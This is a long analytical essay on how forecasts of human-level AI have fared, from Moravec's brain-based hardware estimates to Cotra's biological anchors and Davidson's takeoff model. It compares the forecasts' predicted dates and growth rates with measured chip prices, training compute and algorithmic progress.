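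The spread of these estimates is far wider than the errors that project researchers usually study. Moravec's 10^14 and the figure for cell chemistry are eleven orders of magnitude apart. Epoch AI reports that chip performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold each year. At that rate, it would take about 64 years to cover the difference through cheaper hardware alone.

### How Moravec's estimate and date moved

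*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) looks back on thirty years of these forecasts. The first grew out of frustration with the computer at Stanford, which was far too slow for even simple robot vision. Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were fast enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

| When | Operations a second | Machine | Forecast date for the hardware |
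|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors costing a few billion dollars | About 1984, given an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| Mid-1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

The original texts differ slightly from this recollection. In *Mind Children*, the 1988 book that made the forecast known, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. The 2004 account gives the personal computer's price as $10,000. So does *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), in which Moravec said he cut the price of a commercially viable robot brain from $10,000 to $1,000 for a second book, *Robot*.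 He also gave the hardware date in *Robot* as about 2025, and the 1998 paper gives the 2020s. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a tenfold difference in price shifts the forecast date by five years, so anyone scoring these forecasts has to choose a version first.

Most of the apparent schedule overrun in the 2004 account came from a smaller budget. The date moved from 1984 to 2030, a delay of 46 years, while the computing requirement rose a hundredfold and the budget fell from $3 billion for a machine to $1,000. Moravec noted that computing power doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year in the late 1990s. At the 18-month rate, the higher requirement adds 10 years and the smaller budget adds 32, which together account for 42 of the 46 years.

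In 1974, Moravec did not expect computers to improve so quickly, and he later found that they hadn't. He had expected a government to fund an AI version of the Moon landings, but by the end of the 1970s it was clear that none would. Instead, AI budgets shrank. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later that decade. Budgets fell about as fast as computing became cheaper, so the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990, as it had in 1960. A forecast based only on the price of computing would have missed the effect of shrinking budgets.

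The hundredfold rise in the requirement deserves more suspicion. Moravec raised his estimate both times he revised it, like the repeated increases in the estimates for Swedish railways. He also changed his method each time, first from counting switches to scaling up the retina, and then from one way of scaling to another. But two revisions are too few to establish a bias, and in the 1998 interview Moravec put the new figure at the upper bound of the range in *Mind Children*. He made both revisions after thinking about the problem more, not after a machine running at 10^12 or 10^13 operations a second had proved too slow to think. Nobody yet knows whether his last estimate is closer to the truth than his first.

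### The hardware forecasts against actual prices

Moravec's hardware forecasts were good, and when they were wrong, the machines usually came early. In 1996, Sandia National Laboratories, which designs nuclear weapons, switched on ASCI Red, the first computer to perform a trillion floating-point operations a second. It cost roughly $55 million. Moravec had expected almost exactly this machine from a weapons laboratory in about 2000.

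*Mind Children* predicted that a $10 million computer would reach ten trillion operations a second before 2010. According to Moravec, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured their speed at over ten trillion operations a second. Several more expensive supercomputers had passed that speed earlier in the decade. Some later writers put the milestone in 2008, which is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account.

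By 2017, graphics chips let a home computer do the same. Nvidia's GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, which went on sale that year for $699, was rated at about 11 trillion floating-point operations a second (FLOP/s). AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) gives a consistent range for cheap hardware of 0.3 to 30 billion FLOP/s per dollar, or up to 30 trillion for $1,000. Moravec's *Mind Children* had predicted 2030, so the milestone came about 13 years early.

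In 1998 Moravec forecast that $1,000 would buy 100 trillion instructions per second in the 2020s. In January 2025 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 5080 at $999, rated at about 56 trillion single-precision FLOP/s, and the RTX 5090 at $1,999, rated at about 105 trillion. Prices had roughly doubled since 1998, so the RTX 5090 cost about $1,000 in 1998 dollars. The RTX 5080 also meets the target under Grace's conversion of Moravec's 100 million MIPS to about 30 trillion FLOP/s. Shops have often charged more than the list price, and a graphics card is only part of a computer, but Moravec's date of about 2025 was still nearly exact.

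How accurate the forecast looks depends on whether graphics chips count. These chips are fast because they apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Moravec had general-purpose computers in mind, and an ordinary desktop processor still carries out fewer than a trillion instructions a second. By 2009 he had become less confident. Grace quotes him as writing that the fall in cost had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. The forecast came true on time because the industry switched to graphics chips.

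Forecasters with higher requirements have done worse. Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10^16 operations a second in 2023. The $999 card of 2025 falls short by a factor of about 360, or about 50 if one counts the specialised low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, the larger gap would take nearly 15 more years to close, for an overrun of about 17 years. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for their simplest emulation. They got 2019 by extending the trend for supercomputers and 2042 by extending the trend for ordinary computers. The 2019 date was much too early. Frontier, the American supercomputer that passed 10^18 FLOP/s in 2022, cost about $600 million. At the price of the 2025 card, $1 million buys about 5.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and the same rate of improvement would bring that to 10^18 in about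 2032, a decade before the 2042 date.

| Forecast | Target | Forecast date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 in a supercomputer | About 2000 | 1996 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $10 million | Before 2010 | By 2004 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 for $1,000 | 2030 | By 2017, on graphics chips |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2025, on graphics chips |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | 2023 | Not yet; overrun of perhaps 17 years |
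| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputer trend | 10^18 for $1 million | 2019 | Not yet; perhaps about 2032 |

The forecast date also depends on how much someone would pay for a machine to replace a human worker. Grace objected that Moravec's threshold of $1,000 was far too low. A $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for three years costs 16 cents an hour, while a company might pay $1 million for one that did the work of someone earning $50 an hour. Raising the threshold to $1 million brings the date forward by a bit over a decade. Grace calculated that hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power already cost about $3 an hour in 2015, so "we would already be in the robot revolution" if hardware were all that mattered.

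AI Impacts later turned this comparison into a probability, using the same logarithm as in the first section. It estimated the brain's computing power at between 1 × 10^16 and 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s by comparing how quickly brains and computers pass messages around a network. It then divided this by $2.6 million, the cost of a worker on $100 an hour over three years. By comparing the result with 2017 prices and past rates of improvement, it calculated a wait of between −14 and 41 years. It concluded that there was a 30% chance that human-level hardware had already arrived, and a 45% chance that it would come by 2040.

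### Brain-level hardware without human-level AI

ChatGPT was released in 2022, eighteen years after the Virginia Tech machine. In that time, researchers had to work out how to turn computing speed into ability. If hardware had been the only obstacle, human-level AI should have followed soon after the machine.

Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware for it. In the 1998 interview he allowed ten years each for robots with the abilities of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and a human, in that order. That put humanlike robots about 40 years away, though he thought younger developers might manage it in less than 30. The interviewer pointed out that *Mind Children* had also predicted human-level robots in 40 years when it came out ten years earlier, and asked whether this would be like fusion power, which always seems to be 30 years off. Moravec replied that the hardware date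 had moved closer and that he had become more conservative about the rest. His forecast date for AI had still slipped by ten years between the book and the interview.

The early stages slipped too. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec expected a decade of faster computers to make machines with reptile-like senses and movement possible. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he expected this stage by 2010. Household robots took longer still. In a 2026 interview, retold by the Chinese news site Huxiu in *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), Moravec described his current robot vacuum cleaner as the first to meet the expectations he had held in the 1980s.

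Moravec also expected machines to go through the stages in order, mastering perception and movement before abstract thought. Instead, language models learned to write code and prose while robots still struggled with ordinary housework. Huxiu reports that Moravec had expected engineers to build advanced AI from modules, each programmed for a particular ability. He had not taken seriously the neural networks Geoffrey Hinton was developing down the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon, and was astonished when ChatGPT could pass for a person. He said AI's overall course was broadly on track and would not take long.

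Training was the largest thing missing from the hardware target, though Moravec had expected it to be expensive. His 1998 paper described factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the computer inside a robot, that would learn from large sets of examples and pass the results on to many cheaper robots. Companies now build language models in much the same way. But the target of 100 million MIPS for $1,000 covered only the robot's computer. A factory computer 1,000 times as powerful would perform 10^17 operations a second. Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, passed that speed in 2018, only four years before ChatGPT was released.

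Moravec's forecast left out training, which made the hardware target too easy. At an 18-month doubling time, a factor of 1,000 for training adds 15 years to the wait. He also required a machine that cost only $1,000, which made the target too hard. AI companies proved willing to spend well over $100 million on a single training run, at least 100,000 times his threshold, which takes about 25 years off the wait. The two errors partly cancelled, so his date owes something to luck, but he deserves credit for seeing that AI needed far more computing power than his colleagues believed.

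### Two readings of the record

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes from this history that the method does not work. He wrote it as an imaginary dialogue in which Moravec, in 1988, predicts strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge. In his view, Moravec could plot the first on a graph, but nobody could plot the other two, and ignorance of either is enough to ruin the forecast.

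Yudkowsky's best-known argument compares computation to electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year in which engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, so matching the brain's operations is no better a guide to when AGI will arrive than matching its power supply. The better a programmer understood intelligence, the less computation a mind would need, so it could need less than a brain does or might need vastly more.

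In the dialogue, the fictional Moravec replies that precision hardly matters, because at the pace of Moore's law even an error of three orders of magnitude would move the date by only about ten years. The shift is small because the date depends on the logarithm of the computing power required, as the first section explained. Ten years assumes that computing power doubles every year; if it doubles every 18 months, the shift is 15 years. The reply helps only if the true requirement is within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's computing power, which Yudkowsky doubts.

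The electricity argument goes too far, because AI researchers did have to wait for more computing power, though never for 20 watts. In the 1998 paper, Moravec gave examples from robotics in which programs with 1 MIPS could follow a white line, those with 10 MIPS could guide a missile or an early self-driving van by tracking patches of grey, and those with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Performance that improves with computing power over several orders of magnitude is a reason to forecast from computing power. It does not show that the brain's computing power is the right threshold, so Yudkowsky's objection to that assumption stands.

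Yudkowsky's other evidence is that the dates were wrong, but the record supports him less on this point. *Mind Children* predicted a brain-equivalent supercomputer before 2010, but Moravec did not expect anyone to use such a scarce machine to imitate a person. In 1998 he asked who would tie up a $20 million computer to produce one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. The book placed human-equivalent machines about 40 years ahead, or about 2028. The interviewer in 1998 read it the same way, and Moravec did not object. The 2010 date was therefore for hardware, and the forecast for AI had not yet failed when Yudkowsky wrote. Of Moravec's hardware dates, only the earliest, about 1984, had clearly been missed, and it depended on a government effort that never came. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that he had been wrong himself when he wrote in 1999, at 19, that 2020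 was the most realistic estimate for AI transcending human intelligence.

Others now regard the method as a success. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, called the 1988 hardware forecast "remarkably accurate". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in December 2025 that forecasts based on the brain's computing power have a surprisingly good track record. It singled out the predictions of Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, as having held up well compared with what their contemporaries would probably have predicted. Since 1999 Kurzweil has predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which it must be mistaken for a human in conversation. According to Aigazine, the probability curve Legg published in 2009 peaked in the mid-2020s, had an expected date of about 2028 and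 passed 50% in the late 2020s.

It is fair to compare Moravec's forecasts with those of his contemporaries, but the result depends on which contemporaries are chosen. He wrote in 1998 that many veteran AI researchers thought a few centuries more believable than a few decades, and his forecasts look excellent against theirs. They compare less well with a 1973 survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie. According to a summary cited by Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), almost all the participants expected human-level computing to take more than 20 years, with opinion roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and longer. Those who said 50 years were predicting 2023, without any calculation about the brain. In 1974, Moravec thought the hardware could be ready in ten years if someone paid for it.

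The praise also has a selection problem like the one that affects competing bids. Many people have made such forecasts, and the forecasters mentioned today are those whose dates now look close. None of the three dates for human-level AI had arrived by the end of 2026, so the praise rests on other people's expectations that they will prove roughly right. So far, the record strongly supports Moravec's forecasts of hardware prices but only weakly supports the link from hardware to AI. Another of his predictions, kept in Elon University's archive of old predictions, cannot be scored for some time. He told *Wired* magazine in 1995 that by 2040 there would be no job that people do better than robots.

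### When brain estimates became budgets

For most of this history, nobody lost money when an estimate of the brain's computing power was wrong. That changed when neuroscientists asked for money to simulate a brain. In July 2009 Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, said at a TED conference in Oxford that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. Markram wanted a simulation with realistic cells. Sandberg and Bostrom had estimated the computing power needed for this kind of copying, which is far more demanding than anything Moravec had in mind.

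In 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's proposal, the Human Brain Project, as one of two flagship research projects, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. The project promised to bring together what neuroscientists knew, build computers to simulate the brain, and use the simulations to study disease and design new kinds of chip. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus and threatening a boycott. After mediation, the project replaced its leadership in 2015, Markram lost his executive role, and simulating a whole human brain was no longer the central aim.

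The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €607 million, of which the European Union paid €406 million. It produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, a set of shared research tools called EBRAINS, two large computers modelled on neurons, and personalised brain models that surgeons began to test in patients with epilepsy. It did not produce a simulated human brain, which was its original goal. The organisers kept the deadline and spent about 40% less than planned, but they gave up that goal. This failure would not show up in most studies of cost overruns, which compare budgets and dates for finished projects.

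Markram's team published its main result in 2015, a simulation of 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Other groups simulated far more neurons by making each one much simpler.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Slower than real time by |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, on the Sequoia supercomputer, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 times |
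| RIKEN and Jülich, on the K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times |
| Fudan University's Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Roughly 100 times |
| Mouse cortex, on the Fugaku supercomputer, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 32 times |

IBM's network had six times as many neurons as a human brain, but they were simple units designed to suit a new type of chip, and their wiring only loosely followed a real brain's. The mouse simulation had about one 60,000th as many neurons as IBM's, but it modelled the electrical behaviour of different parts of each cell. Ranking the two by neuron count would therefore put the less biologically detailed one first.

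The 2013 run provides a practical check on one of Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates. Japan's K computer, which could perform about 10^16 FLOP/s, took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 10.4 trillion synapses. A human brain has at least ten times as many. Simulating a network of that size in real time, at the same efficiency, would take about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, some 200 times Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons. The main difficulty was moving data rather than doing arithmetic. The processors spent much of their time fetching data from memory and passing signals to one another, work that an estimate based only on operations leaves out.

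The Fudan simulation came closer to the brain's size, using 14,012 graphics processors and scans of one person's brain. Its designers judged it by whether it reproduced the slow changes in blood oxygen seen in scans of a person at rest, and by its responses in a simple visual task. It could not hold a conversation, although language models that were not designed to copy the brain's wiring had been doing so for two years.

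## How the 2020 biological anchors forecast was built

Moravec's hardware target left out training. Cotra also used the brain as a yardstick but estimated the computation needed to train a comparable AI rather than to run one. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra said the older forecasts predicted AI too soon because they underestimated how much computation it would take to find the right program for the computer to run. Developers now find that program through training, which repeatedly compares a model's output with the right answer and adjusts the model slightly.

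Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review of Cotra's report, uses a Japanese supercomputer capable of 10^17 FLOP/s to illustrate the difference between running a model and training it. The supercomputer could already have run ten copies of the model Cotra had in mind, but training that model would have taken it 300,000 years, even at 10^30 FLOP, the low end of Cotra's main estimates.

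Copies of Cotra's "transformative model", put to work everywhere, would make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, doubling in about two and a half years instead of 25. Cotra thought such a model could be somewhat less capable than a person overall.

### From the brain's speed to the cost of training

Cotra started from Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10^15 FLOP/s, and raised it to 10^16 for the AI. She added a couple of orders of magnitude because human designs tend to be that much worse than natural ones, as cameras are compared with eyes, so the model might have to be much bigger than a brain. She then subtracted one order of magnitude because the model would not have to do everything a brain does.

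A model of this size would have roughly 10^15 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Larger models need more examples to learn from. Using experiments with language models, Cotra estimated that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, so a model ten times as large needs about six times as much data. A reader's comment on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gives the report's middle estimate as 22 trillion data points. If each data point takes H seconds of the model's time, training costs

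10^16 FLOP/s × 2.2 × 10^13 data points × H seconds ≈ 2 × 10^29 × H FLOP

Cotra's simulation multiplied whole distributions instead of middle values, and its result was closer to 10^30 × H.

H, which Cotra calls the effective horizon length, is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model's predictions can be checked after every word. A model learning the computer game StarCraft may play for ten minutes before it wins or loses, and an animal may live for years before it reproduces or fails to. Cotra did not know which of these a transformative model would resemble, so the report has three neural network anchors, each covering a thousandfold range of H.

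The forecast depends heavily on whether long tasks break down into short ones. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that learns to write a good next sentence and can then write a whole essay by repeating that step, without practising on complete essays. If scientific research works the same way, training could need a millionth of the compute that the long-horizon anchor assumes. Technical reviewers found this question the most contentious part of the report, and some thought Cotra's horizons were too long.

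### The other anchors and the weights

| Anchor | What training must match | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to adulthood | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Tasks of one second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A search for something as compact as human DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Tasks of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
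| Neural network, long horizon | Tasks of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by animals with neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | More | 10% |

Summaries of the report give slightly different figures for the neural networks, mostly because of rounding. The midpoints of the three ranges are 10^31.5, 10^34.5 and 10^37.5. Cotra gave the first and last as 10^31 and 10^38, while Epoch AI gives them as 10^32 and 10^37. Astral Codex Ten uses the shortest horizon in each range, which makes all three figures lower. Epoch AI also swaps the weights for short and long horizons. The table uses the weights from Astral Codex Ten, which worked through Cotra's spreadsheet.

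The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP/s by the roughly 10^9 seconds it takes to grow up, which gives 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10^28, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than natural ones and partly because somebody would probably have built a transformative model already if it took so little compute. Cotra still gave the anchor only 5% weight, because AI models had always needed longer than people to learn a task.

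The evolution anchor is the product of about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, 10^20 animals alive at any moment, and 10^5 FLOP/s per animal. The last figure assumes that the average animal does as much computation as a nematode worm. The genome anchor lies between the lifetime and evolution anchors. It assumes a model that has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, runs as much computation as a brain, and needs years to test each attempt. Cotra gave it little weight because nobody builds models like that.

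### Price, algorithms and spending

Cotra assumed that one dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, roughly what an hour's rental of an Nvidia V100 chip provided if the chip ran at a third of its rated speed. Cotra also assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. It had recently been halving only every three or four years, but the longer trend was faster and Cotra expected chips designed for AI to help. The price had fallen by 12 orders of magnitude over the previous 75 years, and Cotra guessed that it would fall by six more over the next 80. Hadshar quotes Cotra's warning that these were the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because Cotra had not interviewed any hardware experts.

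The main source on algorithmic progress was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. They retrained image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower halving, every two years for the anchors that required the most computation and every 3.5 years for the lifetime anchor. She capped total gains at a factor of 100 for the anchors that required the least computation and 100,000 for the evolution anchor. Cotra said in the interview that there was "basically nothing to go on" in setting these limits.

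Cotra forecast that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025. Cotra based the 2040 estimate on the finances of technology companies. The largest companies held $50 billion to $100 billion or more in cash and were worth about ten times as much, so one of them might borrow another $100 billion to $500 billion for such a project. The final training run would be only part of the project's cost, so Cotra allowed $100 billion for that run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling every 2.3 years. Cotra rounds this to two years in the text but uses 2.5 in the spreadsheet.

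Cotra based the spending ceiling on megaprojects. The Manhattan Project cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP, spread over five years, and the Apollo programme cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Cotra supposed that transformative AI might attract 1% of GDP a year for five years. If the whole project cost five times as much as the final training run, that run could cost 1% of one year's GDP. Cotra used megaprojects to estimate how much a country would pay, but not how far the cost might exceed the estimate.

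### From FLOP to dollars to a year

The medium-horizon network is the best anchor to work through, because it contains the middle of Cotra's distribution. The cheaper anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. At 2020 prices, 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost

3 × 10^34 ÷ 10^17 = $3 × 10^17

or 300,000 trillion dollars. From then on, the requirement halves every 2 years and the price of computation every 2.5 years. Spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years.

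| Year | FLOP needed | FLOP per dollar | Cost of the run | Available spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.3 × 10^33 | 4.0 × 10^17 | $13,000 trillion | $1 billion |
| 2030 | 9.4 × 10^32 | 1.6 × 10^18 | $590 trillion | $4 billion |
| 2035 | 1.7 × 10^32 | 6.4 × 10^18 | $26 trillion | $16 billion |
| 2040 | 2.9 × 10^31 | 2.6 × 10^19 | $1.1 trillion | $64 billion |
| 2045 | 5.2 × 10^30 | 1.0 × 10^20 | $51 billion | $256 billion |

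In 2025, the training run costs 13 million times the available spending, a gap of 23.7 doublings. Better algorithms close 0.5 doublings a year, falling compute prices 0.4 and rising spending 0.4, for a total of 1.3. At that rate, the gap closes in 18.2 years, so the run becomes affordable in about 2043.

Cotra's own date is later because progress slows in the full model. In the simple calculation, algorithms are about 3,000 times as efficient by 2043, but Cotra capped the gain at 1,000 times for this anchor. That cap moves the date to 2045. Cotra's curves also flatten gradually as they approach their limits, which pushes the date towards 2050. The same steps put the short-horizon network in the second half of the 2030s and the long-horizon one around 2060. For the evolution anchor, *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* puts the median in Cotra's model at about 2090.

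The full model does this for every anchor and every year. Let w be an anchor's weight, R(t) the computation it requires in year t, and C(t) the computation that the largest budget can buy. Then

P(affordable by year t) = sum over all anchors of w × P(R(t) ≤ C(t))

Each R is a probability distribution, and C is a single number for each year. The 10% chance that no anchor is enough shrinks to 3% by 2100. The result is a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra thought the reasons to expect transformative AI earlier or later than this roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050.

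### Where judgement entered

Cotra chose between reasonable values several times, and each choice moved the forecast date of transformative AI. The table shows estimates of how far each choice moves the worked example's date of 2043. The last row instead gives Cotra's own estimate for the full model.

| Choice | Alternative | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 2 years | Every 16 months, as Hernandez and Brown measured | About 4 years later |
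| Model ten times as large as the brain | Same size as the brain | About 5 years later |
| Price halves every 2.5 years | Every 3.5 years, the recent trend | About 2 years earlier |
| Less probability for cheap requirements, and gradual progress | No such adjustment | At least 5 years later, perhaps 10 |

Cotra assumed slower algorithmic progress than in image classification because image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can improve directly. Researchers can't do that with a transformative model until one exists, and such a model may require progress on several problems at once. This reasoning is plausible, but it does not determine how large the adjustment should be. Cotra acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

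As the first section explained, the forecast lowered the probability that training a transformative model would be cheap. The reduction was largest for a model that would cost $1 million to train and shrank as the cost approached $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that this nearly ruled out their view in advance.

Most of Cotra's large adjustments made transformative AI look more expensive and more distant, whereas planners of large projects usually underestimate cost and time. The main exceptions were the faster fall in prices and the rapid rise in spending to $1 billion by 2025.

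In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post that released the report, Cotra described the estimates as "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share the main graphs widely.

### Objections to the form of the model

Cotra put a wide distribution on the compute requirement but used fixed values for prices, algorithms and spending. This makes the forecast look more certain than it is, because errors in growth rates can matter more than errors in the requirement, as the first section showed. In the worked example, the computation gap closes by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which gives a date of 2043. A factor of 3 would move the date to 2040 and a factor of 2 would move it to 2049, so uncertainty about growth widens the forecast more on the late side.

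The forecast also depends on computation getting cheaper. Epoch AI pointed out that this trend might not last, for example if Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, ended. If prices stopped falling in 2025, the medium-horizon run would still cost $75 trillion after algorithms had improved as much as Cotra assumed they could. At Cotra's growth rate, 1% of American GDP would be about $2 trillion in 2100, so the run would remain unaffordable all century.

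Cotra also acknowledged the problem that someone could have made almost the same estimate in 1960. The brain's speed does not change as algorithms improve, so a forecaster in 1960 might have arrived at the same compute requirement and then expected decades of progress to reduce it. The two forecasts would then differ on how much compute training should take in 2020. Cotra tried to address this by comparing the brain with 2020 technology and by making the distribution wide enough that ten years of algorithmic progress would hardly matter. This helps with a decade of progress but not with the 60 years between the two forecasts.

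Astral Codex Ten questioned why the results agreed so closely. The anchors differ by up to 17 orders of magnitude, yet four of the six give dates within 20 years of 2050, and surveys and forecasting sites gave similar dates. But the agreement between anchors is weak evidence, because they share assumptions about prices and spending. At a growth factor of 2.5 a year, the seven orders of magnitude between the short and long horizons take only about 18 years to cover.

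Astral Codex Ten also tested the model by changing the weights, cutting the spending limit to 0.1% of GDP, slowing economic growth and the fall in prices, and speeding up algorithmic progress. These changes moved the median only to about 2065. Some of them have opposite effects on the forecast date, so the test does not show that the model is insensitive to each one.

### Karnofsky's defence

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted most of the criticisms. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI through one giant training run on very long tasks. He expected narrow systems to spread through the economy, attracting money and producing data, until some combination of them could automate enough research. He also noted that Cotra's model leaves out factors that will almost certainly matter, whereas a climate model tries to include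 every major influence on temperature.

Karnofsky argued that the model was still useful for setting limits on reasonable beliefs. Cotra projected that by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing. They would also have had 40 years to solve other problems. Karnofsky therefore gave transformative AI a 50% chance by then and found it hard to understand anyone who gave less than 25% or more than 75%. He put the chance at 10% or more by 2036, with little sympathy for estimates above 50%, and at two in three by 2100.

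This is a good answer to the complaint that AI will not develop in the way the model assumes. If developers find a method that needs less computation, the model still suggests a date by which they should have enough for the method it assumes. That date is only a soft limit, because research could stall or some tasks could be impossible to learn this way. The model also gives little indication of how early a less demanding method might appear, and Karnofsky's upper figure for 2036 relies mostly on his judgement that too many uncertain things would have to go right.

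His defence also makes the forecast harder to score. His probabilities are compatible with arrival in either 2035 or 2065, each 15 years from Cotra's median of 2050. But Cotra told AXRP that the median deserved more confidence than any other part of the result, so it is fair to measure overruns and underruns against it.

### What Davidson's model added

Cotra's growth rates do not depend on what AI can do, so a model that could do half of all research would not make chips or algorithms improve faster. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, added feedback from AI progress to these growth rates. In Davidson's model, larger training runs let AI perform a larger share of cognitive tasks, including tasks in chip design and AI research. This speeds up research, which makes still larger effective training runs possible.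 Investment also rises as AI's value becomes clear.

Davidson replaced the single threshold with two: the effective compute needed to train AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and the amount needed for 100%. His central estimate of the gap was roughly four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by a constant factor of 3.6 a year, crossing the gap would take 7.2 years. With the feedback, Davidson's median was about three years, which implies that effective compute grows more than twentyfold a year on average.

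Most of the acceleration comes late, because research tasks depend on one another. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks at negligible cost, every task remains necessary, and researchers move to the tasks that are left. Research then speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f), which is 1.25 when AI can do 20% of the tasks, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%. Davidson's model is less strict because it allows some substitution between tasks, but the last few tasks still matter most.

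The feedback also shortens the delay caused by underestimating the computation needed for training. If training needs ten times the expected computation, the delay is 1.8 years when effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, but only about nine months when it grows twentyfold a year. The shorter delay depends on AI speeding up the whole research process. If researchers still have to wait for experiments to finish or new chip factories to open, growth will be slower and the delay longer.

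## How the forecast inputs compare with what happened after 2020

Cotra's forecast of physical computation for 2025 was almost exactly right. She expected that year's largest training run to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP, for a total of 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Even so, Astral Codex Ten concluded in February 2026 that a date in the 2050s for transformative AI "no longer seems plausible". Algorithms had improved much faster than Cotra assumed, and computation was still growing faster than she had forecast for 2025 onwards.

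### Forecast and measured growth

The table gives yearly growth factors. Cotra's figure for spending before 2025 follows from the cost of a training run rising from $1 million in 2020 (10^23 FLOP at 10^17 FLOP per dollar) to $1 billion in 2025. Davidson's figures are the original settings of his 2023 model.

| Input | Cotra, 2020–2025 | Cotra, after 2025 | Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
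| Spending on the largest run | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3 | 1.3 | Barely above 1 | 1.5 |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Left out | Rising, but already in the 3.5 |
| Physical computation | 5.3 | 1.9 | About 2 | 3.6 to 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.4 | About 1.3 | About 3, disputed |
| Effective compute | 6.4 to 7.4 | 2.3 to 2.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 to 15 |

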